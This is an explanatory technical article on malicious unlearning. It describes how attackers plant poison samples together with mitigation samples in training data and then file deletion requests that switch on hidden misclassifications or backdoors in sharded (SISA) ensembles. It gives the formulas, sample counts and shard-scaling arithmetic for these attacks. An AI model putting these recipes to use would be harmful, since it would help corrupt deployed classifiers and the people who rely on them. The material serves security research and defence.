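# Malicious unlearning in ensemble models: how deletion requests can be used to damage a trained ensemble

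## How an ensemble is trained and how it forgets on request

Machine unlearning removes chosen training samples, and whatever the model learned from them, from a trained machine learning model. An ensemble is a set of models, called base models, that predict together, usually by majority vote. Some ensembles use each training sample to train only one base model, so deleting a sample means retraining only that model. In malicious unlearning, an adversary sends unlearning requests, which name training samples whose influence should be removed, because the deletion itself will damage the model. Researchers have tested such attacks mostly on single models and rarely on ensembles, and several conclusions about ensembles are inferred from how they work.

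### Why people can ask for deletion

In the European Union, deletion requests rest on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists six grounds for a request: the organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis exists, the person successfully objects to the processing, the processing was unlawful, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected a child's data by consent. Five exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Consent is the ground most useful to an adversary, who can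 volunteer data for training and withdraw consent later. The organisation then has to erase the data unless it has another legal basis or an exception applies.

Deleting a row from a database does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each building on the last, so a sample used early has some effect on every later step. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why removal is hard. Another is randomness, since the order of the samples changes from run to run and two runs on identical data end with different parameters. There is also no practical way to measure what one sample contributed to the parameters of a deep neural network, so nobody can simply subtract it. The remaining effect can matter to the person whose data was used, because an outsider can sometimes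 query the model to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, a technique known as membership inference.

Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether Article 17 applies to the model as well as the database. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, interprets erasure as covering both the personal data and its influence on the trained model. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, report that some legal scholars think a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method has a proven guarantee, while the French regulator, CNIL, has taken the view that an organisation may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Operators who built their systems to make deletion cheap, which are the ones this kind of attack concerns, would find it harder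 to refuse on grounds of cost.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining from scratch without the deleted samples is the reference point for every other unlearning method. D denotes the training set, F the samples to delete, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning procedure. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which U is exact if, for every choice of D and F, the unlearned model U(A(D), D, F) and the retrained model A(D \ F) have the same probability distribution of outputs at every input. The definition compares distributions because training is random: the same data can produce models with different parameters, so a test for identical parameters could reject even a correctly retrained model.

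Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's parameters instead of fully retraining it. One method estimates the influence of the deleted samples and corrects for it; another trains the model to do badly on them. Some methods limit how much the unlearned model's output probabilities can differ from those of a retrained model. Under ε-certified removal, the ratio of the unlearned model's probability of giving a certain output to the retrained model's must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the ratio can range from about 0.90 to 1.11. Many methods offer only experimental evidence, which is hard to interpret because, as Shrishak points out, training sets with no samples in common can produce models with similar parameters.

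Exact unlearning removes the influence of the deleted data but does not guarantee the quality of the resulting model. If training on the remaining samples alone would produce a harmful model, exact unlearning will produce one too, and several of the attacks depend on this.

### Shared samples and separate shards

In the simplest kind of ensemble, each base model votes for one label, and the ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. Errors that the base models make independently then tend to cancel out. This only helps if the base models differ, and the usual way to ensure that is to train them on different data.

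Bagging trains each base model on samples drawn at random from the full training set. Each sample is put back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Random forests, the best-known example, combine decision trees trained in this way and also randomise which features a tree may use at each split. If each draw is as large as the original data, a given sample has about a 63 per cent chance of entering any one base model's training set. In a bagged ensemble of nine, a single sample is therefore used to train between five and six members on average, and retraining all of those saves little work compared with retraining the whole ensemble. Specialised designs can reduce this work. Shrishak describes a type of forest that stores statistics at the nodes of each tree, which lets the operator remove a sample without rebuilding the whole tree.

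Alternatively, the operator can split the training data into separate pieces, called shards, and train one base model on each. Each sample then influences exactly one base model.

### SISA, step by step

Bourtoule and colleagues turned this idea into a training scheme called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated). It works for most kinds of model, but the operator has to adopt it before training begins.

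The operator first divides the data at random into S shards of equal size. Each base model then trains on its own shard and exchanges nothing with the others, neither data nor parameter updates. The deletion guarantee depends on this isolation. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), an extension of SISA, relaxes it by letting a retrained base model also learn from the outputs of the members that the deletion did not touch, which recovers some accuracy. But if a later request deletes data from one of those members, the influence of that data may remain in the model that learned from it. *IDSISA* proves that the guarantee returns only if the operator also retrains every base model reachable through such links.

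Slicing speeds up retraining inside a shard. The operator splits the shard into R slices and trains the model in R stages. The first stage starts from random parameters and trains on the first slice. Each later stage continues from the previous stage's parameters and adds the next slice to the training data, so the last stage uses the whole shard. After each stage, the operator saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Slicing suits models that can resume training from a saved state, such as neural networks. It doesn't help with decision trees, which have to be rebuilt when data is added.

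When a user asks for a prediction, every base model receives the input, and the ensemble aggregates their votes by returning the majority label. Some operators average the base models' confidence scores instead. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training a model to learn how much weight to give each vote, but this improved accuracy only modestly, and any model trained on user data would itself be subject to deletion requests.

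When an unlearning request arrives, the operator looks up the shard and slice that hold the sample. If the sample is in slice r, the operator loads the checkpoint saved before that slice was added, removes the sample, and repeats the training from stage r onwards. A sample in the first slice has no earlier checkpoint, so that base model starts again from random parameters. The other S − 1 base models stay unchanged, so the scheme can cut retraining work by a factor of up to (R + 1)S/2 for a single request.

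Training each base model on only a fraction of the data lowers accuracy, because the models may be weak and the vote makes up for only part of this. When Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, one using purchase records and the other photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, the same set-up lowered top-5 accuracy by 19.45 points. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss on complex tasks to about two points.

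Most authors class SISA as exact unlearning. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as the representative exact method, and the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) also classes it as exact. Two papers on attacks call it approximate: *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) and Zhang, Tan and colleagues' *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), which reserves "exact" for retraining a single model from scratch. The labels probably differ because the papers compare SISA with different models. A SISA ensemble matches one that never received the deleted sample, which makes it exact by the definition above, but it does not behave like one large model trained on all the remaining data.

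The proof assumes that people choose their deletions without regard to the model they have seen. Mercuri and colleagues note that this may be unrealistic, since a person who learns of a model's decision about them has a new reason to ask for deletion.

### A vote among nine base models

For example, a lender might split 9,000 past loan records into nine shards of 1,000, and each shard into five slices of 200. For one new applicant, six base models vote to approve and three to refuse. The vote gap, which is the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up, is three.

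A past customer asks the lender to delete a record in shard four, slice three. The lender loads the checkpoint that base model four reached after two slices and trains it on 599, then 799, then 999 records. The other eight base models do not change. If base model four was one of the six that voted to approve and it still does, the count stays at 6 to 3. If it changes sides, the count becomes 5 to 4 and the gap falls from three to one. If it was instead one of the three that voted against approval and it changes sides, the gap grows to five.

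The applicant still gets the loan whatever base model four does. To change the outcome, at least two base models must switch from approval to refusal, which requires deletions in at least two shards. A second deletion in shard four would only retrain base model four again. This follows from counting the votes, so it holds for any vote with the same split. Experiments are needed to show how many base models an adversary can actually switch, and how many samples that takes.

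### Poisoning and backdoors

An ordinary deletion seldom changes many predictions, because one sample in a thousand has little influence on the model. An adversary can make a larger change more likely by planting samples before training. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a poisoning attack as the injection of malicious data into a training set to corrupt the model. Some poisoning attacks are meant to lower overall accuracy. Others are meant to cause errors on chosen inputs, for example to make a face recognition system misidentify one person. A poison sample is one that the attacker plants to produce the error.

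A backdoor is a targeted form of poisoning. The attacker adds a distinctive pattern, the trigger, to some training samples and gives them a label of their choice. In images, the trigger can be a small sticker in a corner or a change too faint for a person to notice. The trained model handles normal inputs correctly but returns the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Researchers measure the effect by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. They also need the accuracy on normal inputs to interpret this rate, because a model that gave every image the attacker's label would score 100 per cent but be obviously faulty.

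Unlearning lets an attacker delay the effect of poisoned training data. Alongside the poison samples, the attacker plants mitigation samples that cancel the poison's effect as long as they stay in the training data, so the model looks normal when the operator tests it. The attacker then requests the deletion of the mitigation samples, and the poison takes effect once the model has unlearned them.

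### The attacker's powers and aims

Liu and colleagues distinguish three roles. A data contributor can place samples in the training set, a requesting user can ask for deletions, and a user with access can query the model and see its predictions. One person may hold all three roles, as is normal on a service that trains on its customers' data. Whatever their role, attackers also differ in what they know. The weakest knows nothing about the model's design or parameters, while the strongest knows the parameters, the training data and the unlearning procedure. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who contributes some samples and later requests deletions, but sees neither the model nor anyone else's data. They mention crowdsourcing, where people are paid to submit data to a shared set, as a realistic way to contribute the samples. Other attacks need no planted data and consist entirely of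 deletion requests.

In an ensemble, an attacker may also know which shard holds a given sample, a kind of knowledge the survey's scheme does not include. A mitigation sample can cancel a poison sample only if both are used to train the same base model. If samples are randomly assigned to nine shards, any two planted samples share a shard one time in nine, so an attacker who cannot see the assignment has to plant more of them. Some refinements of SISA make the assignment easier to guess. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a variant for a company operating in several countries, which groups samples by how likely their owners are to request deletion. S K and colleagues group samples by their features and estimated influence on the model. Both changes reduce retraining. They could also help an attacker place samples in the same shard, though neither paper tests this.

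The damage takes four main forms. The first is errors on inputs the attacker chooses, as with a backdoor. The attacker wants everything else to keep working so that nobody investigates. The second is a general loss of accuracy, which is cruder and easier for the operator to notice. The third is a broken deletion guarantee, where predictions are as good as before but the model still depends on data that the operator has told someone is gone. This harms the person who asked for deletion and also the operator, who may be in breach of the law. The fourth is extra computation, because requests scattered over many shards force the operator to retrain many base models.

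In a related attack on privacy, the attacker compares a model's answers before and after a deletion to learn about the deleted data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* reports a test of this attack on a SISA ensemble with five shards that averaged its members' scores. The attack was weaker than against a single retrained model, and the paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes the influence of any one sample. Dilution should also hinder an attacker who wants to cause errors, but an attacker who can plant many samples does not have to rely on the influence of a single record.

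### Use in 2025 and 2026

Research on sharded ensembles continues. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) applies SISA to speech. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) uses two and four shards to locate faults in electrical equipment, and deletes data corrupted by failing sensors. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) uses up to 20 shards. With five shards, honest deletions of one per cent from a single shard, repeated up to ten times, lowered the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) by no more than 0.001 from 0.98. This gives a rough idea of how little harm deletion does when it isn't malicious.

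Some systems called SISA are not ensembles in the sense used here. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, train four shard models to control power grid equipment, then merge them by averaging before deployment. With only the merged model deployed, there is no vote and therefore no vote gap, so the arithmetic in the lending example does not apply.

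These experiments do not show how many organisations, if any, run sharded ensembles in production, but there are reasons to expect few. *To forget is to preserve* (2026), on medical imaging, calls it impractical to convert an existing model to SISA, and *SoK* considers approximate methods more practical because every added shard is another model to train and maintain. Demand for deletion also looks modest. Of the 764 organisations that answered the EDPB's survey, most had received no erasure request in the previous two years, and about 70 per cent received fewer than ten a year. However, more than half of the respondents were public bodies, and the figures do not separate organisations that train models on personal data from those that do not.

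It is unclear whether anyone has carried out such an attack outside research. Researchers built and ran the attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogue, but a survey of papers is a poor place to look for real incidents. A victim might also never recognise an attack, since each request can be lawful and can name data that the sender did contribute.

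## Poison hidden until a deletion request: from single models to ensembles

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack that pairs poison samples with mitigation samples. The paper was presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, and its experiments used only single models. A shorter paper from 2024 extended the attack to ensembles.

### An attack on a single image

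The attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong label to one target image that is not in the training data, and to classify all other images as usual. The attack uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. While the mitigation samples stay in the training data, the model labels the target correctly and passes inspection. After the attacker gets them deleted, the operator retrains from scratch on the clean data and the poison, and the new model gives the target the attacker's label.

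Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that uses a model to filter out explicit images. An attacker prepares the model to classify an explicit image of a politician as safe, then sends the deletion request shortly before an election.

The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and be able to compute gradients on a trained model, for example by having a copy of the training data. They also have to pick the target before planting any poison, which *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, a later paper, lists among the main limitations of existing attacks.

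### How gradient matching makes the planted images

Di and colleagues use gradient matching to find small pixel changes that make a model trained on the altered images mislabel the target. The method comes from *Witches' Brew* (2020), an earlier paper on ordinary poisoning. Searching for the changes directly would take far too much computation, because the attacker would have to train a new model to check each candidate.

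A gradient shows how the model's error on a sample changes as its parameters change, and each training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the planted images have nearly the same gradient as the target image would have if it carried the wrong label. Every step that fits the planted images then also pushes the model towards the wrong label for the target, even though the target is not in the training data. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

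φ = 1 − (g_T · g_P) / (‖g_T‖ ‖g_P‖)

Here g_T is the gradient for the target image paired with the label the attacker wants the model to learn, and g_P is the sum of the gradients for the planted images with their own labels. φ is 0 when g_T and g_P point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular, and 2 when they are opposite.

The same formula produces both the poison samples and the mitigation samples. In one experiment, the target was a picture of a deer that the attacker wanted the model to classify as a bird. The poison samples were pictures of birds, with pixels adjusted so that their gradient matched the gradient for the target labelled "bird" on a model trained only on clean data. The mitigation samples were pictures of deer, adjusted to match the gradient for the target labelled "deer" on a model trained on both the clean data and the poison, because the mitigation samples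 have to correct that model's error.

No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person checking the data would therefore see ordinary, correctly labelled images of birds and deer. Making each set for a neural network took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

Matching the gradients on a single trained model is a shortcut that gives the attacker no guarantee that either set will work. The parameters change during training, so the gradients may not match at other points in training.

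The cancellation is exact in a simpler case, with two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a loss of −y·f(x). The attacker can add each poison image a second time with the opposite label. The losses of the two copies, −y·f(x) and +y·f(x), then sum to zero whatever the model's parameters are. But half of these images have visibly wrong labels, and the operator can defeat this method by removing any image that appears with both labels.

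### Results on single models

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacker controlled 300 poison samples and 300 mitigation samples, each 0.6 per cent of the training set. Di and colleagues ran the attack five times on each of six neural network architectures, with a different target each time.

| Architecture | Runs in which the poison worked (of 5) | Runs in which it worked and the mitigation samples had hidden it |
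|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 3 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 1 |

The poison worked in 24 of the 30 runs, and the mitigation samples hid it in 14 of those 24, so hiding the poison was harder than making it work. Five runs are too few to rank the architectures. For ResNet-34, the paper's main text gives a success rate for hiding of 70 per cent or more, but its detailed results give 50 per cent.

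Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because the attacker can test sets of planted images privately and use only one that works. If one attempt in five succeeds, ten attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. This strategy assumes the attacker can imitate the operator's training closely. Some planted images worked on a different architecture from the one used to make them, but there were only three runs for each pair of architectures.

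The attack also worked on a much simpler model, a linear support vector machine trained to separate animals from machines. With 100 poison samples, 200 mitigation samples and pixel changes of at most 8, the poison worked in seven of ten runs, and the mitigation samples hid it every time.

The attack was less reliable on larger images. On two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the poison worked in only 25 to 50 per cent of runs, even though the attacker altered about 13 per cent of the training data. Accuracy changed by up to seven points, which an operator might well notice. The attack was also less reliable against several targets at once. With ten targets, the poison worked on 21 per cent of them, and the mitigation samples hid it in only 15 per cent of those cases.

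Hiding the poison also depends on the ratio of mitigation samples to poison samples. In a separate series of runs on ResNet-18, with poison at 1 per cent of the training set, an equal number of mitigation samples hid the poison in 80 per cent of the runs where the attack worked. Halving the mitigation samples reduced this rate to 40 per cent. Keeping them at 1 per cent but raising the poison to 1.5 per cent reduced it to 20 per cent.

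### From one model to a vote

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to ensembles in *Malicious Unlearning in Ensemble Models*. Three of the five authors also worked on the survey by Liu and colleagues. The abstract describes the same sequence of poison, mitigation samples and deletion. According to the abstract, earlier work had shown this only on single models. It reports a high attack success rate on ensembles but does not give the rate, the type of ensemble, the number of base models or the number of planted samples.

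Those details affect how to interpret a high rate. If all the base models train on the full data set, each receives every planted sample, and the attacker is in effect running the single-model attack several times at once. In a sharded ensemble, the planted samples are spread over the shards, and the number of shards affects how many samples the attacker needs.

Suppose every base model receives all the planted samples, and the poison works on each model independently. Majority voting then strengthens an attack that usually works on a single model and weakens one that usually fails. In a rough calculation with nine base models, poison that works on each with a probability of 80 per cent wins a majority for the attacker's label 98 per cent of the time. If the probability is 40 per cent, it wins a majority only 27 per cent of the time.

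To keep the poison hidden, a majority of the base models must also label the target correctly before the deletion. On ResNet-50, the mitigation samples hid the poison in only one of the four runs where the poison worked. A vote among such models would probably reveal the error before the deletion.

Real base models would not be independent, because they share the target and the planted images, and some targets are easier to attack than others. Voting therefore probably has less effect than these figures show.

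### Why the result is an ordinary poisoned ensemble

Let C be the clean data, P the poison samples and M the mitigation samples. The operator trains on all three and then deletes M. If the unlearning is exact, the definition in the previous section gives

U(A(C ∪ P ∪ M), C ∪ P ∪ M, M) ≈ A(C ∪ P)

where ≈ means that the two models have the same probability distribution of outputs. The right-hand side does not contain M. An attacker who had planted only P, and never asked for a deletion, would have ended up with the same distribution. The request lets the attacker hide the poison and choose when it takes effect, but gives no extra power over the final model.

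In a SISA ensemble, the argument applies to each base model separately. Each retrained base model has the same distribution as one that never received the mitigation samples, and the others do not change. The votes therefore have the same distribution as those of an ensemble trained only on C and P, with the remaining samples in the same shards. So any proven limit on what P can do to the ensemble through ordinary poisoning also applies after the deletion.

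This follows from the definition of exact unlearning and, like the SISA guarantee, holds only if the attacker chooses M without seeing the trained model.

*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024), a study of poison removal, supports the same point. It considers operators who have found only some of the poison in their training data. Retraining from scratch without the samples they had found repaired only 40.68 per cent of the poison, because the new model learned the trigger again from the samples they had missed. Schoepf's method repaired 93.72 per cent. These experiments used single models, but any base model in an ensemble would also relearn the trigger if its shard still contained enough poison.

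Hiding the poison also reduces how much of it an attacker can plant, because every mitigation sample takes the place of a possible poison sample. In the ResNet-18 experiments, poison at 1 per cent of the training set worked in 83 per cent of runs, and poison at 0.5 per cent worked in 33 per cent. An attacker who can plant only 1 per cent in total therefore succeeds much less often if they split it evenly between poison and mitigation samples. At 2 per cent in total, the even split made no measurable difference, since 1 per cent of poison worked as often as 2 per cent. Each figure comes from six runs.

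### When hiding the poison is useful

Mitigation samples are useful only if the operator's tests would otherwise reveal the poison, and a test of overall accuracy would not. ResNet-18 scored 82.13 per cent when trained on clean data, 81.88 per cent with the poison added, and 81.80 per cent with both the poison and the mitigation samples added.

Mitigation samples matter more when a test could reveal the error itself. For a backdoor, the test might scan the trained model for hidden triggers. For an attack on a single image, the operator would have to test that image or one very like it. If the operator tests only once, before deployment, the mitigation samples let the model pass. If the operator repeats the test after every deletion, before using the retrained model, the attacker gains almost nothing.

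The poison is in the training data from the start, and the mitigation samples add to the number of planted images that an inspection could find. However, Di and colleagues found that the poison and mitigation samples had much the same features as clean images of their classes, so a filter that removes unusual samples would probably miss them. They acknowledge that defences designed for ordinary gradient matching might also work against their attack.

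Liu and colleagues describe one defence, checking that the samples named in a request were in the training data, but the attacker's request would pass this check. Carrying out the request also destroys evidence, since an investigator who later finds the poison will no longer have the samples that hid it.

### When control over timing is useful

Ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the operator deploys the model. Di and colleagues consider their attack more dangerous partly because the attacker can choose a later date.

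In the paper's example, though, the attacker could use ordinary poison and not post the image until the election. The same is true of backdoors, where the attacker decides when to show the trigger. Delaying the poison's effect matters more when other people control the input. If the target is a face that passes a security camera every day, ordinary poison would cause errors from the first day, and someone might investigate long before the attacker was ready.

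The operator also has some control over when a deletion happens, since the law requires erasure without undue delay but not instantly. An attacker who sends requests gradually may see little effect until near the end. In the backdoor attack by Zhang and colleagues, deleting the first half of the mitigation samples raised the attack success rate by an average of only 9.61 percentage points, and deleting the second half added 71.97. An operator who noticed the pattern halfway through could prevent most of the damage by stopping the deletions.

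### What changes under approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning may produce a model that differs from one trained on C and P. If some influence of the mitigation samples remains, it continues to suppress the poison, and the attack is weaker than it would be after exact unlearning.

An approximate unlearning method can also do damage itself, so a deletion request can give the attacker a new way to harm the model. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) demonstrates requests that look much like legitimate ones but cause a catastrophic loss of accuracy when such a method processes them.

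A strong formal guarantee of deletion also preserves the attack, because it limits how far the result can differ from full retraining in either direction. Suppose the poison would work on a fully retrained model with a probability of 80 per cent, and the operator's method offers ε-certified removal with ε = 0.1 for the whole batch of deletions. The guarantee covers the 20 per cent chance of failure as well as the 80 per cent chance of success, so the probability of failure must be between 0.2 × e^(−0.1) and 0.2 × e^(0.1), or about 18 to 22 per cent. The attack therefore succeeds about 78 to 82 per cent of the time.

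Di and colleagues tested one approximate method, Amnesiac Unlearning, on a single model. With this method, the operator stores the change that each batch of training data makes to the parameters. When a deletion request arrives, the operator subtracts the changes from every batch that contained a deleted sample, then trains briefly on the remaining data. The poison worked in two of five runs, and in both the mitigation samples had hidden it before the deletion.

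However, average accuracy was only 72 to 77 per cent before the deletion, when the planted samples were still in the training data, compared with 91.3 per cent for the clean model. The paper does not explain this drop. An operator would probably notice a drop of that size, so the result is weak evidence that the attack can stay hidden in such a system.

Di and colleagues expect their attack to work against any approximate method with a proven guarantee, but they lacked the computing resources to test other methods, including SISA. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) tests a later backdoor attack of the same kind under SISA and two other unlearning methods.

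## A backdoor switched on by deletions in a sharded ensemble

Zhang and colleagues have published the most detailed test so far of a hidden-poison attack on SISA. They call the attack BAU and report the number of base models and planted samples in each experiment, so readers can work out how the number of planted samples needed grows with the number of shards.

### An attacker who cannot see the model

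Unlike the attacker in Di and colleagues' work, the BAU attacker knows nothing about the model or anyone else's data, and cannot change how the operator trains. They choose the trigger in advance and do not optimise it, so preparing the samples takes very little computation and the same samples can work against different models.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with so little information may have to plant more samples. The attacker also cannot use some kinds of backdoor, such as semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature like a plaid shirt. Existing semantic backdoors require either putting poison samples into every training batch or fine-tuning the finished model on them, and someone who only contributes data can do neither.

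### Noisy copies of one image

BAU comes in two versions. One targets a single image x. The attacker makes slightly different copies of it by adding random noise:

x′ = clip(x + δ), with each value in δ drawn uniformly from −σ to σ

The clip function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. The poison samples are noisy copies of the image with the label the attacker wants, and the mitigation samples are noisy copies with the correct label. With 5 poison samples and 15 mitigation samples, three quarters of the copies have the correct label, so the model learns to classify the image correctly. Once the operator deletes the mitigation samples, all the remaining copies have the wrong label.

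The poison half of this method comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), where five noisy copies were enough to plant the error without any knowledge of the model. The method has much the same weakness as the mirrored labels in the previous section, because an operator who searches the training data for near-duplicates could find near-identical images with different labels.

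### A faint square and a brighter one

The other version is a true backdoor, which works on any image that shows the trigger. The trigger is a square of four by four pixels in the bottom right corner, and the attacker adds it to ordinary images:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·α·w

Here m is 1 for the pixels under the square and 0 elsewhere, w is pure white, and α sets the strength of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.5 for greyscale images and 0.7 for colour images. By this formula the square replaces the pixels under it, so at α = 0.5 it is mid-grey and easy to see against a black background.

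The poison samples carry the attacker's label. The mitigation samples keep their correct labels and have a brighter square, made with a larger α. The brighter square affects the model more strongly, so each mitigation sample does more to stop the model from associating the square with the attacker's label. A fainter square in the poison samples is harder to notice, but the attacker then needs more poison samples.

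### Results on a single model

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and three other sets of small images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 of clothing, and GTSRB has 34,799 of German traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues trained a different small neural network on each set, ran every experiment five times and reported the averages.

The single-image attack on one model used five poison samples and 15 mitigation samples, except on CIFAR-10, where it used ten mitigation samples. The tests covered the original image and 50 new noisy copies. On all four data sets, the attack success rate was 0 per cent before the deletion and 100 per cent after. Accuracy on the normal test images never fell by more than 0.34 percentage points.

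The trigger attack needed more samples. Zhang and colleagues deleted the mitigation samples in ten equal batches, retrained the model from scratch after each batch, and measured the attack's success on test images with the square added.

| Data set | Poison samples | Mitigation samples | Success before deletion | After half the deletions | After all deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 150 | 4.84% | 16.83% | 93.92% |
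| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 100 | 1.90% | 6.56% | 88.95% |
| GTSRB | 300 | 600 | 5.09% | 22.07% | 78.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 100 | 0.45% | 5.24% | 77.66% |

Most of the rise came in the second half of the deletions. On Fashion-MNIST, deleting the last ten mitigation samples raised the rate from 44.47 to 88.95 per cent.

Each of these figures comes from a new model trained on all the poison samples and whatever mitigation samples remained, so they show how few mitigation samples it takes to suppress the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, 50 mitigation samples held the success rate of 300 poison samples to about 5 per cent, and even ten lowered it by 20 points. The attacker therefore needs nearly all of the deletions to go through. On Fashion-MNIST, an operator who refused the last tenth of the requests would halve the attack's success.

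### Results with three to nine shards

For the SISA experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided all the training data, including the planted samples, at random into three, five, seven or nine shards, without slicing. The ensemble predicted by majority vote. They planted more samples as the number of shards grew, so that the attack reached a similar level of success each time. The results therefore show how many planted samples a successful attack needs, but not how often an attacker with a fixed number of samples would succeed.

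The table gives the numbers for the trigger attack, with poison samples first and mitigation samples second.

| Data set | S = 1 | S = 3 | S = 5 | S = 7 | S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 / 150 | 150 / 450 | 200 / 600 | 300 / 800 | 400 / 1,100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 / 100 | 150 / 200 | 200 / 300 | 250 / 300 | 300 / 400 |
| GTSRB | 300 / 600 | 600 / 1,100 | 1,000 / 2,000 | 1,300 / 2,500 | 1,500 / 2,800 |
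| CIFAR-10 | 300 / 100 | 700 / 300 | 1,000 / 600 | 1,200 / 700 | 1,500 / 1,000 |

The poison used against a single model amounted to less than 1 per cent of the clean training data, and the mitigation samples to less than 2 per cent. With nine shards, the attacker had to plant 4,300 images on GTSRB, or 11 per cent of the full training set, and just under 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Few contributors to a large shared data set would control that much of it.

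The deletions would also stand out. The attacker on GTSRB needs 2,800 samples deleted, while Bourtoule and colleagues cite work suggesting that real deletion requests affect about one sample in a million. Splitting the requests among many accounts would make them look less connected, but the total would still be far above normal.

The single-image attack still required far fewer resources. Its success rate rose from 0 per cent before the deletions to 100 per cent after them for every number of shards tested.

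| Data set | S = 1 | S = 3 | S = 5 | S = 7 | S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 / 15 | 20 / 50 | 30 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 60 / 70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 | 10 / 30 | 15 / 40 | 20 / 40 |
| GTSRB | 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 | 10 / 30 | 15 / 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 20 |

On CIFAR-10, 30 planted images among 50,000 were enough to control how an ensemble of nine models classified one picture. The attack needed twice as many planted images as it did without sharding, but they were still a tiny fraction of the data.

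### Linear growth

In discussing their results, Zhang and colleagues say the number of poison samples an attacker needs grows almost linearly with the number of shards. Their figures support this description over the claim in their introduction that sharding can "exponentially increase" the number. On CIFAR-10, the trigger attack needed 300 poison samples with one shard and 700 with three. Exponential growth at that rate would have required about 8,900 at nine shards, but 1,500 were enough. A straight line that adds 150 samples per extra shard stays within 100 samples of every measured value.

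The attacker's work grows linearly with the number of shards, so doubling the shards roughly doubles the work, which someone with many accounts might be able to manage. If the growth were exponential, an operator could make the attack impractical for almost anyone by adding a few shards.

### Why more shards require more poison

A simple model explains the linear growth. Suppose a base model learns the backdoor once its shard contains t poison samples. If the operator assigns samples at random, n poison samples put about n/S in each shard. The attacker therefore needs

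n ≈ S × t

The attacker needs to backdoor only a majority of the base models to win the vote, but under random assignment this barely reduces the number of poison samples required. With 2,700 poison samples and nine shards, each shard receives 300 on average, with a standard deviation of only 16, so by the time five shards have enough poison, the other four nearly do as well.

An attacker who can choose the shards can leave almost half of them alone. For an odd number of shards, they need

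n = t × (S + 1)/2

With nine shards this comes to 5t instead of 9t. The five-shard attack is more fragile, because it wins by five votes to four and fails if a single poisoned base model gives the correct answer. An attacker who has poisoned all nine shards still wins if four of the models give the correct answer. In either case, the mitigation samples have to be in the same shards as the poison they hide.

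The next table compares the results of both formulas with the number of poison samples Zhang and colleagues used at nine shards. In both formulas, t is set to the number they used against a single model.

| Attack and data set | t | Random shards, 9t | Chosen shards, 5t | Used at S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, MNIST | 50 | 450 | 250 | 400 |
| Trigger, Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 450 | 250 | 300 |
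| Trigger, GTSRB | 300 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Single image, MNIST | 5 | 45 | 25 | 60 |
| Single image, Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Single image, GTSRB | 5 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Single image, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 45 | 25 | 10 |

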